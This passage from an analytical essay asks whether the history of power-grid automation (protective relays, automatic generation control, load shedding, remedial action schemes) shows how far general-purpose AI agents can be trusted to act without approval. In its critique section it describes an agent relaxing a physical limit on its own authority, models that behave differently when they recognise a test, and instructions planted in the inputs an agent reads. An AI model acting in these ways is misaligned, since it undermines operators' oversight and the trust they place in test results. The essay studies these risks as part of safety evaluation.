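# What grid automation history suggests about granting autonomy to general-purpose AI

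## How grid equipment came to act without asking a person

Grid automation is equipment that opens circuits, changes the output of power stations or cuts off customers without a person approving each action. Utilities began installing it in the first years of the twentieth century, and no large grid today could run without it. Its history is now also cited in the debate over how much autonomy to give general-purpose AI models, which are learned systems, such as large language models, that can attempt many kinds of task. Developers are connecting these models to tools that let them act, and somebody has to decide which actions need a person's approval. Some people treat the grid as evidence that serious powers can be given to machines safely if it is done carefully. Others think a circuit-breaker relay and a language model have so little in common that the comparison misleads. Much of the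 disagreement depends on what the grid's automatic devices do and who decided that they could do it.

### Balance, faults and the control room

Electricity is hard to store cheaply in bulk, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry-funded body that writes and enforces grid reliability standards, likens each of the continent's four large grids to a single machine in which every generator turns in step. The speed of that machine is the grid's frequency, which is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow and frequency falls; when supply exceeds demand, frequency rises. Small deviations are constant and harmless, but a large one makes turbines vibrate and can damage their blades,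 and its effects spread across the grid. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that approves NERC's standards, gives the example of a big generator failing in Kentucky and frequency dipping from Miami to Toronto.

A fault is a short circuit, often caused when lightning, a branch or an animal gives the current an unintended low-resistance path. Unless something disconnects the line, the very heavy current that results can wreck equipment and lower the voltage in the surrounding area.

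Grid operators monitor conditions across a utility's territory from control rooms. As FERC describes the job, they coordinate continuously with one another to keep supply and demand balanced. They order power stations to raise or lower output and switch lines in and out. Much of their work is preparing for failures. Under the N-1 rule, they must keep the grid in a state that could survive the loss of its most important single line or generator. After such an unplanned loss, called a contingency, they have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state that would survive the next one. Human operators work on roughly that timescale, but a fault can do its damage in well under a second.

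### Protective relays

A protective relay detects a fault and automatically opens a circuit breaker, a heavy switch that can interrupt the current. Historians of the field date the first protective relay to 1902 or 1905. According to IEEE's reference article *Relay Protection*, a relay monitors quantities such as current, voltage, frequency or impedance (the ratio of voltage to current, which drops when there is a short circuit on the line) and signals a breaker to open when the values indicate danger.

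The rule inside a relay can be very simple. The standard teaching example, used in the opening lecture of NPTEL's *Fundamentals of Power System Protection*, is an overcurrent relay, which trips if the current exceeds a reference value. The old induction-disk version applied this rule mechanically. Current through a coil turned a metal disk against a spring, and a heavier current turned it faster. If the disk reached the end of its travel, it closed an electrical contact and the breaker opened, as *Introduction to Protective Relaying* explains. Engineers could make the relay slower by giving the disk further to travel.

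Those delays matter because several relays usually detect a fault at once, and only the nearest one should act, so that the rest of the grid stays live. Engineers therefore give the more distant relays longer delays. If the nearest relay fails, a backup trips a moment later, but this disconnects a larger part of the network. Many relays also reclose, meaning they reconnect the line after a preset pause. Designers assume that by then the cause, such as a lightning flash, has gone. If the fault is still there, the relay disconnects the line again, and it stays out until a crew has dealt with the problem.

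A relay must often respond and trip a breaker within a few thousandths of a second, according to a reference page on protection from EPFL, the Swiss technical university. One cycle of the grid's alternating current lasts about seventeen thousandths. The operator in the control room learns of the trip afterwards. In some places, legislation or operating rules prescribe the clearing time. Otherwise, the utility's protection engineers decide it, and they calculate the settings for each relay before the line goes into service.

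### Automatic generation control

Unlike relays, which may sit idle for years, the devices that balance supply and demand work all day. The fastest is the governor, a speed controller on each generator that feeds the turbine more steam or water when its shaft slows, much like cruise control in a car. Governors respond within seconds, without an outside signal. They stop a fall in frequency but do not bring it back to 60 hertz.

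Automatic generation control (AGC) does that. Utilities have used it since the late 1940s, and *A Dynamic Stability and Performance Analysis of Automatic Generation Control* (2020) traces its central idea to N. Cohn and R. Brandt, who proposed it independently. Each stretch of the grid has a balancing authority, an organisation responsible for matching supply and demand inside its borders, and the idea lets each one do its share using only measurements of its own. The control software reads the frequency and the power flowing across the lines to neighbouring areas, typically every two to six seconds, and combines them into one number, the area control error (ACE). Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock errors, the formula is:

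ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B, the frequency bias, is a negative number that gives the megawatts the area must contribute to the wider grid for each tenth of a hertz of deviation. In an example from NERC, an area with a bias of −50 has arranged to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310, while frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10 and the second adds 5, so the error is −5 megawatts. The area should generate 5 megawatts more, even though the grid as a whole has a little too much power, because its own 10-megawatt shortfall is larger than the 5-megawatt reduction it must contribute.

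The bias term also keeps areas from working against each other. When a large generator fails in one area, governors everywhere increase power output, and neighboring areas export more than they scheduled. Software that corrected only for the exports would reduce those areas' generation at the worst moment. If the bias term is set to match the governors' real response, it offsets the extra exports, so the helping areas' error stays near zero and the area that lost the generator makes up the shortfall.

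Automatic generation control (AGC) is allowed only to raise or lower the output of participating generators. It acts over one to ten minutes. Operators watch the same error figure and adjust by hand when they see fit. The whole industry uses the same formula for the error, but each balancing authority runs its own software. NERC's *Balancing Authority Control* sets minimum requirements for how often the data must be received and how accurate it must be.

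### Underfrequency load shedding

Sometimes the shortage is too big for governors to correct, and AGC is far too slow to help. Underfrequency load shedding, which spread across North America after the 1965 Northeast blackout, disconnects some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. When frequency falls to a preset value, a relay that measures it opens the breakers feeding a predefined block of customers, within a fraction of a second or a few seconds. Programmes usually work in stages, disconnecting further blocks at lower frequencies.

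Long before any emergency, planners choose the frequencies that trigger automatic load shedding and the share of demand to drop, and utilities choose the circuits. Nobody in the control room decides who loses power on the day. Of all the powers utilities have given to machines, this one fits least well with the idea that only harmless actions can go without approval, because even a correct operation cuts power to thousands of customers who did nothing to cause the emergency.

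### Remedial action schemes

A protective relay disconnects faulty equipment. A remedial action scheme (RAS), formerly called a special protection scheme, takes a pre-planned corrective step when defined grid conditions occur, often by disconnecting healthy equipment. For example, a remote hydroelectric plant might send its power to a city over two lines. If one line fails while the plant is at full output, the other may overload, or the plant's generators may fall out of step with the rest of the grid. A scheme that detects the open breakers on the failed line can trip two of the generators at once, which reduces the load on the remaining line to a level it can carry.

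A remedial action scheme usually takes breaker positions and power flows as inputs, sometimes from several substations, and is permitted only a short list of actions. How fast it must act depends on the problem. FERC's staff describe instabilities that develop over milliseconds to minutes, while an overheated line may have an emergency rating that lasts for hours. Many schemes act only after a rule or an operator has switched them on, or "armed" them, because the grid is in the state they were designed for. The owner's engineers write the logic. Under *Remedial Action Schemes*, a standard that NERC's board adopted in 2016, the regional reliability coordinator, which has the highest operating authority over a wide area, must approve the logic before the scheme goes into service.

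### Software that only advises

Control rooms also run programs that are far more complex than any relay but cannot act on the grid. State estimation fits measurements, some of which are missing, late or wrong, to a mathematical model of the network to find the most plausible value of every voltage and flow. Contingency analysis starts from those values and simulates hundreds or thousands of possible line and generator failures, commonly every few minutes. It lists the overloads and voltage problems that would result, and an operator uses the list to decide whether to shift generation in advance.

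Software that only advises operators can still do damage when it fails. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, before a blackout that spread from Ohio into Canada and New York, the regional coordinator's state estimator and contingency analysis were effectively out of service for nearly four hours, and alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had stopped without its operators noticing. Neither failure opened or closed a breaker, but FirstEnergy's operators still believed their system was sound as its lines dropped out, and they did nothing to reduce the strain on it.

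More sophisticated grid systems do not necessarily have more authority to act. Contingency analysis simulates the possible failure of thousands of pieces of equipment, but its results only inform operators. An overcurrent relay, which simply compares the current on a line with a set limit, is allowed to cut off power to a town without an operator's approval.

### Four features of the devices that act

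Utilities' trust in these devices tends to be explained by the same four features: a narrow function, prior study, deterministic behaviour and step-by-step extension. Some of the four devices fit this description better than others.

Relays are the clearest example of automation with a narrow function. Engineers identify each relay function by a standard number, such as 21 for distance, 51 for time-overcurrent and 87 for differential, so they know from the number what a device is for. A narrow function limits what one relay can do, but not the combined effect of many. In the 2003 blackout, relays tripped one line or generator after another. Most were protecting their own equipment as intended, but the blackout grew with each trip.

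The evidence that justifies letting grid equipment act without asking a person comes from prior study. For relays, engineers calculate fault currents and time delays, and for remedial action schemes, they simulate the particular contingencies. No one could list in advance every mismatch between generation and load that automatic generation control (AGC) would meet, so researchers studied the control rule itself. Cohn's early work, for instance, found that setting the frequency bias too large in magnitude does less harm than setting it too small.

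A deterministic device always gives the same output for the same input, so a bench test is informative. A technician can feed a known current into a relay, time the trip, and expect the same result next week unless a part has worn or failed. Determinism does not protect against a bad setting, which will cause the same error every time the same conditions arise.

Grid equipment gained autonomy in steps over decades. According to PAC World, a trade magazine for protection engineers, electromechanical relays dominated from the 1900s to the 1960s. Solid-state versions arrived in the 1960s and 1970s, and digital ones from about 1990. An overcurrent relay's job stayed the same throughout, so each new technology took over a job whose limits engineers already understood. Automatic control also widened in scope, from a single line to an area's generators and then to schemes that link distant substations.

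AGC fits this group least well, because it acts continuously, on many power stations at once, in response to any mismatch between supply and demand. Like the others, though, it follows a fixed rule, is permitted very few actions, and has a person watching it.

### General-purpose models, agents and a scale of authority

Grid researchers were already studying neural networks for forecasting demand in 1990, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Machine learning of this kind builds a mathematical model from example data, where an engineer would otherwise start from physical equations. A modern network may have billions of adjustable parameters. A demand forecaster is still a narrow tool that takes in weather and past consumption and outputs a demand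 estimate.

A general-purpose AI model is a learned model that can attempt many kinds of task instead of one fixed function. For example, the same large language model can summarise a maintenance log, write a program or propose a switching plan. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. The connection matters more than the model here, because a language model that only reads a control room's alarms and drafts a report cannot open a breaker, but the same model can do so without further training once it has a login to the control system.

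Ability is how well a system performs a task, and authority is permission to act without a person approving each action. Four levels are enough to describe most arrangements.

| Level | What the person does | On the grid | An AI agent in a control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Reads the output and acts, or does not | State estimation, contingency analysis | Recommends taking a line out of service |
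| Acts after approval | Approves each action beforehand | Switching software that waits for an operator's confirmation | Prepares the switching commands and runs them once an operator agrees |
| Acts while supervised | Watches and can step in | Automatic generation control | Adjusts generator output with an operator following along |
| Acts alone | Learns of the action afterwards | Protective relays, underfrequency load shedding, an armed remedial action scheme | Switches lines at any hour with nobody watching |

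Each level applies to an action, so one system can operate at several levels. An agent might file reports alone, adjust a set point under supervision and need approval before it opens a breaker. Chen and colleagues want interfaces that let people validate the output of learned systems and stay actively engaged, which in practice rules out the bottom row. Arming a remedial action scheme blurs the levels a little, because the operator consents in advance to an action that may never happen, and the scheme acts alone if the trigger occurs. That consent is meaningful because the operator knows which condition will trigger the scheme and what it will then do.

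## The case for treating the grid as a model

People who take the grid as a model for AI want any machine that acts without approval to be as predictable as an armed remedial action scheme. They would give a general-purpose model authority over one defined job at a time, after somebody has shown how it behaves in bad conditions, and ask for more evidence where a mistake could do more damage. Few of them want to keep AI off the grid, and the group includes equipment makers that sell AI and a grid operator that plans to use more of it.

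### Planning for bad days

The most developed version of this case comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run warehouses, airlines, supply networks and the like. In *Assured Autonomy* (2026), Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues start from what they call the autonomy paradox, the idea that a system needs more structure around it as it gains freedom to act. They argue that average performance is a poor guide to safety because rare failures can account for most of the harm.

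In their view, the power grid already works this way, because its rules require it to stay within limits through any credible contingency. Planners also go beyond the N-1 rule with N-1-1 studies, in which they simulate the loss of one line or generator, take whatever corrective steps the rules allow, and then simulate the loss of a second. A plan fails if the second loss brings the system down, even if it would work nearly every day of the year.

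Two formulas capture the difference between planning for ordinary days and planning for bad ones. Write θ for the plan, x for the conditions it meets, C(θ, x) for the resulting cost, and P₀ for the planner's best estimate of how likely each condition is. An ordinary planner picks the θ with the lowest average cost:

minimise over θ: E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P₀

A robust planner allows for P₀ being wrong. She considers a set of plausible alternatives to it and picks the θ that does best under the worst of them:

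minimise over θ: the maximum over P of E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from P, where P is any member of that set

Invented numbers show how an ordinary planner and a robust planner can choose differently. A cheap plan costs 10 on an ordinary day and 1,000 if two particular lines fail together, while a cautious plan costs 14 and 100. If the double failure happens one day in a thousand, the cheap plan averages about 11 and the cautious one about 14, so the ordinary planner chooses the cheap plan. If a stormy season could make it one day in a hundred, the averages at that rate would be about 20 and 15, so the robust planner chooses the cautious plan. The N-1 rule is blunter than either formula because it requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component, however unlikely that loss is.

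Dai and colleagues want AI that speeds up grid control to meet the same standard. Its decisions should be deterministic and certifiable (someone can demonstrate their limits in advance), and its design should prevent them from breaking a physical limit. Large language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same alarm could lead to two different commands. Engineers can turn off this randomness, but a repeatable command could still overload a line.

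The paper proposes that language models handle the interface and the explanations, while optimisation software that respects the grid's limits settles the actions. To simulate bad days, it favours flow-based models, which draw a random starting point and then follow fixed equations, so that engineers can replay any scenario exactly. If monitoring showed the AI components straying, the grid would fall back on a conservative dispatch of generators, then on automatic protection, and as a last resort on load shedding. The AI would get more autonomy only when each important property, such as staying within limits or recovering from an error, had a measurable warning signal, a response fixed in advance and somebody assigned to take charge.

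The paper presents all this as a design proposal and does not claim that flow-based models perform better in practice. Its history is also thin, limited to a short passage in the conclusion claiming that societies accepted high-energy machines by surrounding them with controls, standards and contingency procedures. The planning studies it describes are real and routine, but they mostly govern how people run the grid. Whether relays and load shedding gained their authority through similar study is a separate question.

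### Sorting uses by the harm they could do

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, sort uses of AI by what a failure could cause instead of by the mathematics involved. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (transmission and distribution) gives autonomous protection, in which a learned system would do a relay's job, as an example of a high-consequence use that may need a fallback and a way for people to take over. A customer's energy report is a low-consequence use and can tolerate much more automation.

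One model can fall into both classes. Stewart and colleagues describe AI that watches for wildfire risk near power lines. If it only alerts an operator to a line sparking in dry weather, a false alarm takes a few minutes of the operator's attention, but if the alert automatically disconnects the line, the same false alarm blacks out a town.

These models would enter service much as relays do. Engineers would test a model against simulations and field data, preferably on a "digital twin", a detailed simulator that mirrors the real grid, and then run gradual field trials. In some designs a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that simulated data tends to leave out odd cases that occur on real grids, and the inaccuracies can add up to around 10 per cent.

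They also cite a learned system that already acts on the grid at Entergy Louisiana, a utility. It uses smart-meter data to spot transformers near failure, and it has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption by rerouting power and isolating problems. These figures depend on estimates of what would have happened without it. Still, the example suggests that a learned system can be trusted with some authority in a narrow job, though it is not evidence about a general-purpose system.

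Equipment makers have proposed a firmer rule. In 2025 the International Society of Automation published a briefing, *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, though not as its official position. The briefing grew out of research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, with a working group of suppliers such as ABB, Honeywell and Schneider Electric. Howard Gugel of NERC also took part. NERC had published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024.

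The group wanted a "bright line" beyond which no generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or other content, acts alone. It distinguished these models from classical machine learning, such as a demand forecaster, and graded each use by how important the controlled system is.

| System under control | Generative AI | Classical machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest criticality, e.g. a control system whose misuse could cause a cascading blackout | Guides the operator, who decides; no autonomous action | May act in place of the operator |
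| Medium criticality | Suggests specific actions; the operator chooses | May act autonomously |
| Lowest criticality | Works as an assistant, with limited autonomous actions | May act fully autonomously |

The group sets its restriction on generative AI only for the top row, but in practice the restriction also covers the middle tier, because the operator makes every decision there too.

The group's reason is determinism. A generative model may respond differently to the same input, and engineers cannot use formal methods to prove mathematically that it does only what its designers specified. The group argues that classical machine learning can be deterministic and therefore testable. That description is generous, since the group also says these algorithms may keep learning in use. Suppliers also sell the products listed in the right-hand column as cleared for autonomous action, which is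 a reason to read that column with some care.

In one of the briefing's own invented scenarios, a machine-learning forecast overstates how much power an electric-vehicle charging station can draw. An AI assistant passes the advice on, the human operator accepts it, and the overloaded feeder disconnects. The rule would miss this failure, because the forecast could have been repeatable and still wrong, and a person had approved the action.

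The nuclear industry supplies the group's best precedent. In the 1990s, American reactors relied on circuit boards that could shut a reactor down without an operator, and engineers tested the boards' logic rigorously. By the early 2010s, plants had replaced the boards with small computers whose software ran well past 20,000 lines, a length some engineers regard as the upper limit for formal methods. The plants' licensing submissions discussed performance testing as a substitute for these methods, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually approved the upgrades. For certain systems with extreme consequences, engineers also enclosed the computer in a simple logic device that they could test completely and that kept the computer within set bounds.

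This precedent supports the idea that complex machines can earn authority, but it also weakens one of the group's objections to generative AI. Regulators accepted software in a very dangerous job after it had become too large to prove correct. If proof was not necessary there, its absence cannot settle the question for language models. The argument has to depend on how well testing, or a device that constrains the model, could replace proof.

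The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 per cent of the state's electricity demand, has taken a similar position on language models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), it welcomes machine learning for forecasting and faster decisions, and describes large language models as promising "supportive tools" when combined with governance rules and expert oversight. Its objections include scarce training data from the power industry, a poor grasp of physical principles, cybersecurity risks, probabilistic answers, and a limit on how much text a model can consider at once. Better models could remove some of these problems, most obviously the limit on text.

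### The argument in steps

No single author defends the whole position, but its parts fit together as follows.

1. *Historical claim.* Utilities let grid devices act alone because engineers had first studied what each device would do.
2. *Historical claim.* Those studies concentrated on failures and rare conditions, and a device's authority went no further than the studies covered.
3. *Historical claim.* Under this practice, machines have taken drastic actions for about a century at a risk that society accepts.
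4. *Principle.* A machine that could do comparable harm should meet a comparable standard before it acts alone.
5. *Claim about AI.* A general-purpose model with control of important systems could do comparable harm.
6. *Claim about AI.* Nobody can yet produce evidence of that standard for a general-purpose model in high-consequence work, because its output varies, it can attempt too many things, and its failures in rare conditions are hard to predict.
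7. *Claim about AI.* For some narrow or low-consequence jobs the evidence is within reach, or a simpler device that engineers have tested can limit the damage.

General-purpose models should gain authority one job at a time, as the evidence for each job arrives. Until then, wherever a mistake would be serious, they should advise or act only with approval.

The historical premises do little to support the caution in that conclusion. Someone who knew nothing about relays could accept premises 4 to 6 and, on that basis, refuse to let a language model open breakers. The history does give a reason for optimism, because utilities that insisted on evidence eventually gave machines real authority, including the power to black out part of a city. If premise 1 is false, and utilities handed over control because they had no alternative, the argument for caution still stands but the optimism loses its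 main example.

Technical progress could weaken premise 6 more than the others, though a more capable model would not overturn it by itself. Dai and colleagues call model quality necessary but not, on its own, evidence of safe operation. A long record of good advice would not be enough either. The suppliers' briefing retells a fictional story in which operators find an AI tool helpful, come to depend on it, and then let it control the breakers because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes than they do. By the standard in premise 4, those operators give it control too soon, since nearly all of the tool's record would come from ordinary days.

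### What a general-purpose model could do today

Under this argument, a general-purpose model in the control room of a large transmission operator could read alarms, answer questions about them, and recommend taking a line out of service, but the operator would decide whether to do so. The model could not switch the line alone, and operators could not arm it in advance, as they do a remedial action scheme, because they could not predict what it would do. On less important systems, it could carry out small tasks on its own, and it could draft reports or reply to customers with little supervision.

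A general-purpose model could also help build automation that does act alone. For example, it could draft the logic for a new remedial action scheme. The finished scheme would follow fixed rules, and engineers could simulate it and the reliability coordinator could review it like any other. Only the scheme would have the authority to act, not the model that drafted it.

The same reasoning gives similar results outside the grid where the stakes are easy to rank. In hospitals, Dai and colleagues would automate administrative work and low-risk allocations, but put formal limits on decisions such as emergency triage. The suppliers intend their bright line for all 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure. Their scheme is simplest to apply in electricity and nuclear power, because regulators there have already graded control systems by the consequences of failure. An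 AI agent that handles a company's email, code and payments has no such grading, so somebody would have to create one before using this reasoning to decide which of the agent's actions need approval.

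## The case that the comparison misleads

A critic can grant that engineers studied relays carefully and still think the relays' record tells us little about general-purpose AI. On this view, relays earned trust because each has a narrow job, usually fails by itself, and behaves in service as it did on the test bench. A general-purpose model may lack all of these properties. Some people who accept this argument would keep such models away from dangerous equipment altogether, while others would judge them by a new kind of evidence. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument as applied to the grid, but writers on weapons, aviation, cloud computing and energy control have supplied most of its parts.

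### Open-ended inputs and actions

An overcurrent relay measures a current and can open a breaker. It can go wrong by tripping when it should not, tripping late or failing to trip, and engineers can work out the consequences of each error. An AI agent with a login to the control system can go wrong in far more ways. It may read alarms, emails, maintenance notes and weather reports, any of which could contain a mistake or an instruction an attacker has planted. It may issue any command its login permits, in any order. Planners simulate the trigger and response of a remedial action scheme in advance, but no engineer could simulate every combination of inputs and commands for such an agent.

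Unlike a relay, an agent can even change its task. Suppose it has to schedule generators for the next few hours and no schedule respects every limit. It could make the problem solvable by relaxing a limit, for instance by letting a line run hotter than its rating. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for using AI agents in energy systems, lists this as a failure mode and classes it as using authority that nobody granted.

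Defenders of the grid model reply that engineers can limit an agent's authority without limiting its capability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, rate the two separately, so that a very capable agent may hold little authority. They also consider whether a person could undo the action, as with a coding agent's change to a software repository but not a command to a chemical process. Cloud computing already works roughly like this. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only gave advice, and six could investigate but change nothing. The remaining two could alter a live system, but only with a restricted set of tools or transactions.

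This answers the worry about actions better than the worry about inputs. An agent that can only choose among three set points may still choose the wrong one because of a misleading maintenance note. But planners could simulate all three choices, and if the grid survives each of them, they no longer need to predict which one the model will choose.

### Copies that fail together

Relays can spread a disturbance, as they did in the 2003 blackout, but a worn part in one relay does not damage the others, and a backup takes over if that relay fails. Copies of an AI model, however, share the same parameters, so an input that misleads one may mislead them all.

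A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose each of ten substations has a controller that misreads a certain kind of storm one time in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the chance that two or more controllers go wrong in the same storm is about 1 in 22,000. If the controllers are copies of one model and react identically, all ten go wrong together one time in a thousand. The risk with real copies would fall somewhere in between, because each would see different local data.

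Self-driving cars provide a real example of a shared fault. Dai and colleagues note that in December 2025 a US regulator disclosed a Waymo recall over a software problem that could make its vehicles pass stopped school buses. They also doubt that a second model can reliably check the first, since the two often share training data and weaknesses.

Dai and colleagues want grid planners to prepare for correlated outages, such as those caused by extreme weather. They do not discuss copies of a model failing together, but a defender of the comparison could extend the idea by treating all copies as a single component whose loss the grid must survive. That would cap the number of substations one model could run. But a mistaken model, unlike a failed line, can keep issuing commands, so planning studies would have to cover wrong actions as well as missing ones.

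Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who draw on long experience of assuring systems such as aircraft flight control, include "What is the system?" among their four questions for AI safety frameworks. They worry that the frameworks draw the system's boundary too narrowly. A utility would make this mistake if it assessed only one copy of an AI model in one substation. Engineers in older industries know how to ask this question, which favours defenders of the comparison, but the data on how often copies err together would still be missing.

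### Systems that could recognise a test

A relay responds to a technician's test current exactly as it would to the same current from a real fault. A language model's input may include signs that the situation is staged, such as an oddly tidy set of alarms or a substation that does not exist. A model that picked up on those signs could behave carefully in the test and differently in service, without anyone intending it. If that happened often, more testing would reveal little about how the model behaves in service.

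Defenders can answer by making tests harder to tell from real work. In a shadow trial, the model receives live alarms and issues commands that go nowhere, while the operators carry on as usual. This removes most of the clues, although a model that checks the effect of its commands might notice that nothing has changed. Defenders can also rely on physical limits, which constrain a model whether or not it recognises a test. The critic's argument still holds as long as engineers cannot rule out that a model behaves differently under test, however often current models actually do so.

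### The cautious conclusion

If engineers cannot list a model's possible errors, cannot assume that its copies fail separately and cannot take its test results at face value, then no general-purpose model can meet the standard that relays met. Extending autonomy gradually, which worked for the grid, would then mislead people. Each new generation of relay took over a job that engineers already understood. An AI agent that moves from summarising alarms to switching lines takes on a new job, and a thousand good summaries are little evidence of how well it will switch lines.

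M.L. Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, is the clearest advocate of banning generative AI where people could be hurt. Her paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) is mainly about weapons, but she would extend the ban to "any safety-critical system", meaning any system that could directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. The ban would last until researchers can predict when a model will hallucinate (make something up) and developers have real-world test facilities.

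Her best evidence comes from self-driving cars, which also rely on learned models. In 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software effectively filtered out the rear section. Braking for objects that do not exist has caused about twice as many crashes as missing real ones, and nobody knew how common such braking was until researchers had data from cars on the road.

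Other parts of her case are weaker. She writes that neural networks give a different output on every run, but a trained network with sampling switched off should normally give the same output for the same input. Many of her figures on poor reasoning come from GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Even so, her concern still applies to any model whose errors nobody can predict.

Cummings uses historical comparison herself. She points out that military drones went through 30 years of development before their first deployment, while generative AI went from a founding paper in 2014 to a commercial language model in 2020. It therefore skipped most of the middle stages of testing in which engineers learn how a technology fails. These dates somewhat exaggerate the contrast, since research on neural networks began long before 2014. But she is asking for a longer period of testing, and a defender of the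 grid model could accept nearly all of that.

Official advice is also cautious. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in six other countries, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes. But it recommends introducing AI in general in stages, from test rigs to realistic equipment and then to live systems, with conventional automation to fall back on.

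*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) tested language models on optimal power flow, the problem of choosing generator outputs within the grid's physical limits. It concluded that their answers are not yet reliable even as decision support, which would rule out even the lowest level of authority for this task. In the trade publication RTO Insider, Dej Knuckey warned of "importing stochastic behavior into systems designed for determinism" unless the industry soon defines what reliable AI means.

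None of these writers claims that granting trust step by step is itself the danger, and no work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to defend that claim for the grid. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) comes closest. It objects that companies are deploying language-model agents in safety-critical settings before anyone has a theory for certifying them, and it proposes building that theory.

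Defenders of the grid model can accept that the evidence is missing and still think it could be produced. American nuclear regulators accepted performance testing for software that was too long to prove correct. The defenders would also say that the alarm-summarising agent is a poor example because, under their method, a record in one job never replaced a study of the next. On this view, the worry about false comfort applies to organisations that skip the study because the agent has been helpful so far. Many organisations could well do this, but the fault would lie in their discipline rather than in the method.

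### The permissive conclusion

The same three differences can support more autonomy. Determinism, a fixed function and complete bench tests are useful criteria because they usually go with a low rate of harm and are easy to check in a relay. A general-purpose model would fail these criteria even if it caused fewer blackouts than any alternative. Human operators would fail them too, and utilities still let them run the grid. On this argument, the criteria suit relays, but regulators should judge a model by its results.

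The idea is older than language models. In his aviation slides *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, Rushby considered the loss of Air France flight 447, when the automation handed a difficult situation to the pilots without warning. Software could have followed the advice given to pilots, which was to hold pitch and thrust, or done better, but such software falls "outside standard certification concepts". He added that this must not become a "getout". An undated Quartz article, *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*, reports a broader proposal from the writer David Weinberger. He would have regulators decide what a system should optimise for, which they could do without expert knowledge of how a neural network works internally.

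Recent papers make parts of this argument, but not the whole. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a mathematical reason not to demand complete explanations. An explanation with no errors would have to be as complex as the model, so nobody could follow one for a large model. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) calls on certification bodies to accept evidence that monitors gather while a system runs, in addition to checks made beforehand.

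*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) goes furthest towards replacing the old criteria. It proposes a certificate, issued before deployment, that a model's probability of failure stays below a chosen limit across a defined range of inputs. An assessor would not need access to the model's internals. The method resembles the qualification evidence that regulators expect for aircraft software, but it bounds a rate of failure, whereas a relay engineer would predict each response.

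The guarantee does not cover inputs outside the defined range, and separate software has to detect them as they arrive. This is a serious gap for a grid, because the range would have to include the rare storms and double failures that matter most, and a utility may have little data on them. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) adds that a certificate of accurate predictions can fail when conditions drift. Certificates for a model's stated reasons failed under different conditions, when data was scarce or engineers had compressed the model, so neither kind of certificate could replace the other.

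Energy researchers have conceded part of the argument for more autonomy. *A-CPES* keeps AI agents out of protection and the fastest frequency control, where engineers need determinism and the ability to approve a design by testing a sample of it. It uses agents for decisions that take minutes to days and chooses their role by other criteria, such as how hard an error would be to reverse and how long a person has to react. For schedules revised every fifteen minutes, it rejects requiring an operator to digest each result before acting, because the operator could not keep up. But it also rejects letting the agent make the final decision when no schedule satisfies every limit.

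No one in this literature argues that good results would justify letting a general-purpose model control a transmission grid alone. The closest complaint from the industry is about narrower tools. *AI could make power grid more efficient* (Colman, 2026) reports advocates' claim that years of rejections by regulators have discouraged utilities from pursuing new wildfire technology. Writers who share the cautious side's evidence may still reject its remedy. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), from GCSP, a Geneva security-policy centre, calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons but prefers strict testing and governance to an outright ban.

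### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Evidence cannot settle how much risk a society should accept, or whether the public should bear that risk while a technology matures. One of Cummings's objections to self-driving trials is that the public does bear it. Several other disputes are easier to settle with evidence.

1. Do limits on an agent's commands contain the harm it can do? Engineers could feed an agent misleading inputs and simulate the worst command open to it at each moment.
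2. How often do copies of a model make the same mistake? Researchers could run many copies through one simulated storm with different local data, then repeat the exercise with models from several developers.
3. Do models act differently under test? Their behaviour in staged scenarios and in shadow trials should match if they do not.
4. Does good work in one job predict good work in the next? If agents that summarise alarms well also write safe switching plans, gradual trust has some basis. If the two are unrelated, the cautious critics are right about false comfort.
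5. Would a general-purpose model do better on bad days than the people or software it replaced? Zhao and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for controlled comparisons in live systems that measure recovery and side effects. Neither of the two systems that could alter a live service had reached it. On the grid, the bad days are so rare that simulation would have to supply most of the cases.
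6. Did relays and automatic schemes have to meet the old criteria before they could act alone? Both camps assume that they did. If utilities often installed a device because they had no alternative and studied it properly afterwards, the cautious side is holding AI to a standard that the grid's own machines did not meet, and the permissive side is asking for an exemption that they already had.

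## Whether study or urgency gave grid automation its authority

Engineers usually did some study before they switched on a grid device, and it helped them choose the settings. But they often left people out of the decision to act because nobody could respond in time, a blackout had just exposed a weakness, or the alternative cost too much. The history therefore only partly supports the assumption that grid devices had to be proven before they could act alone.

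### Relays had no trial period as advisers

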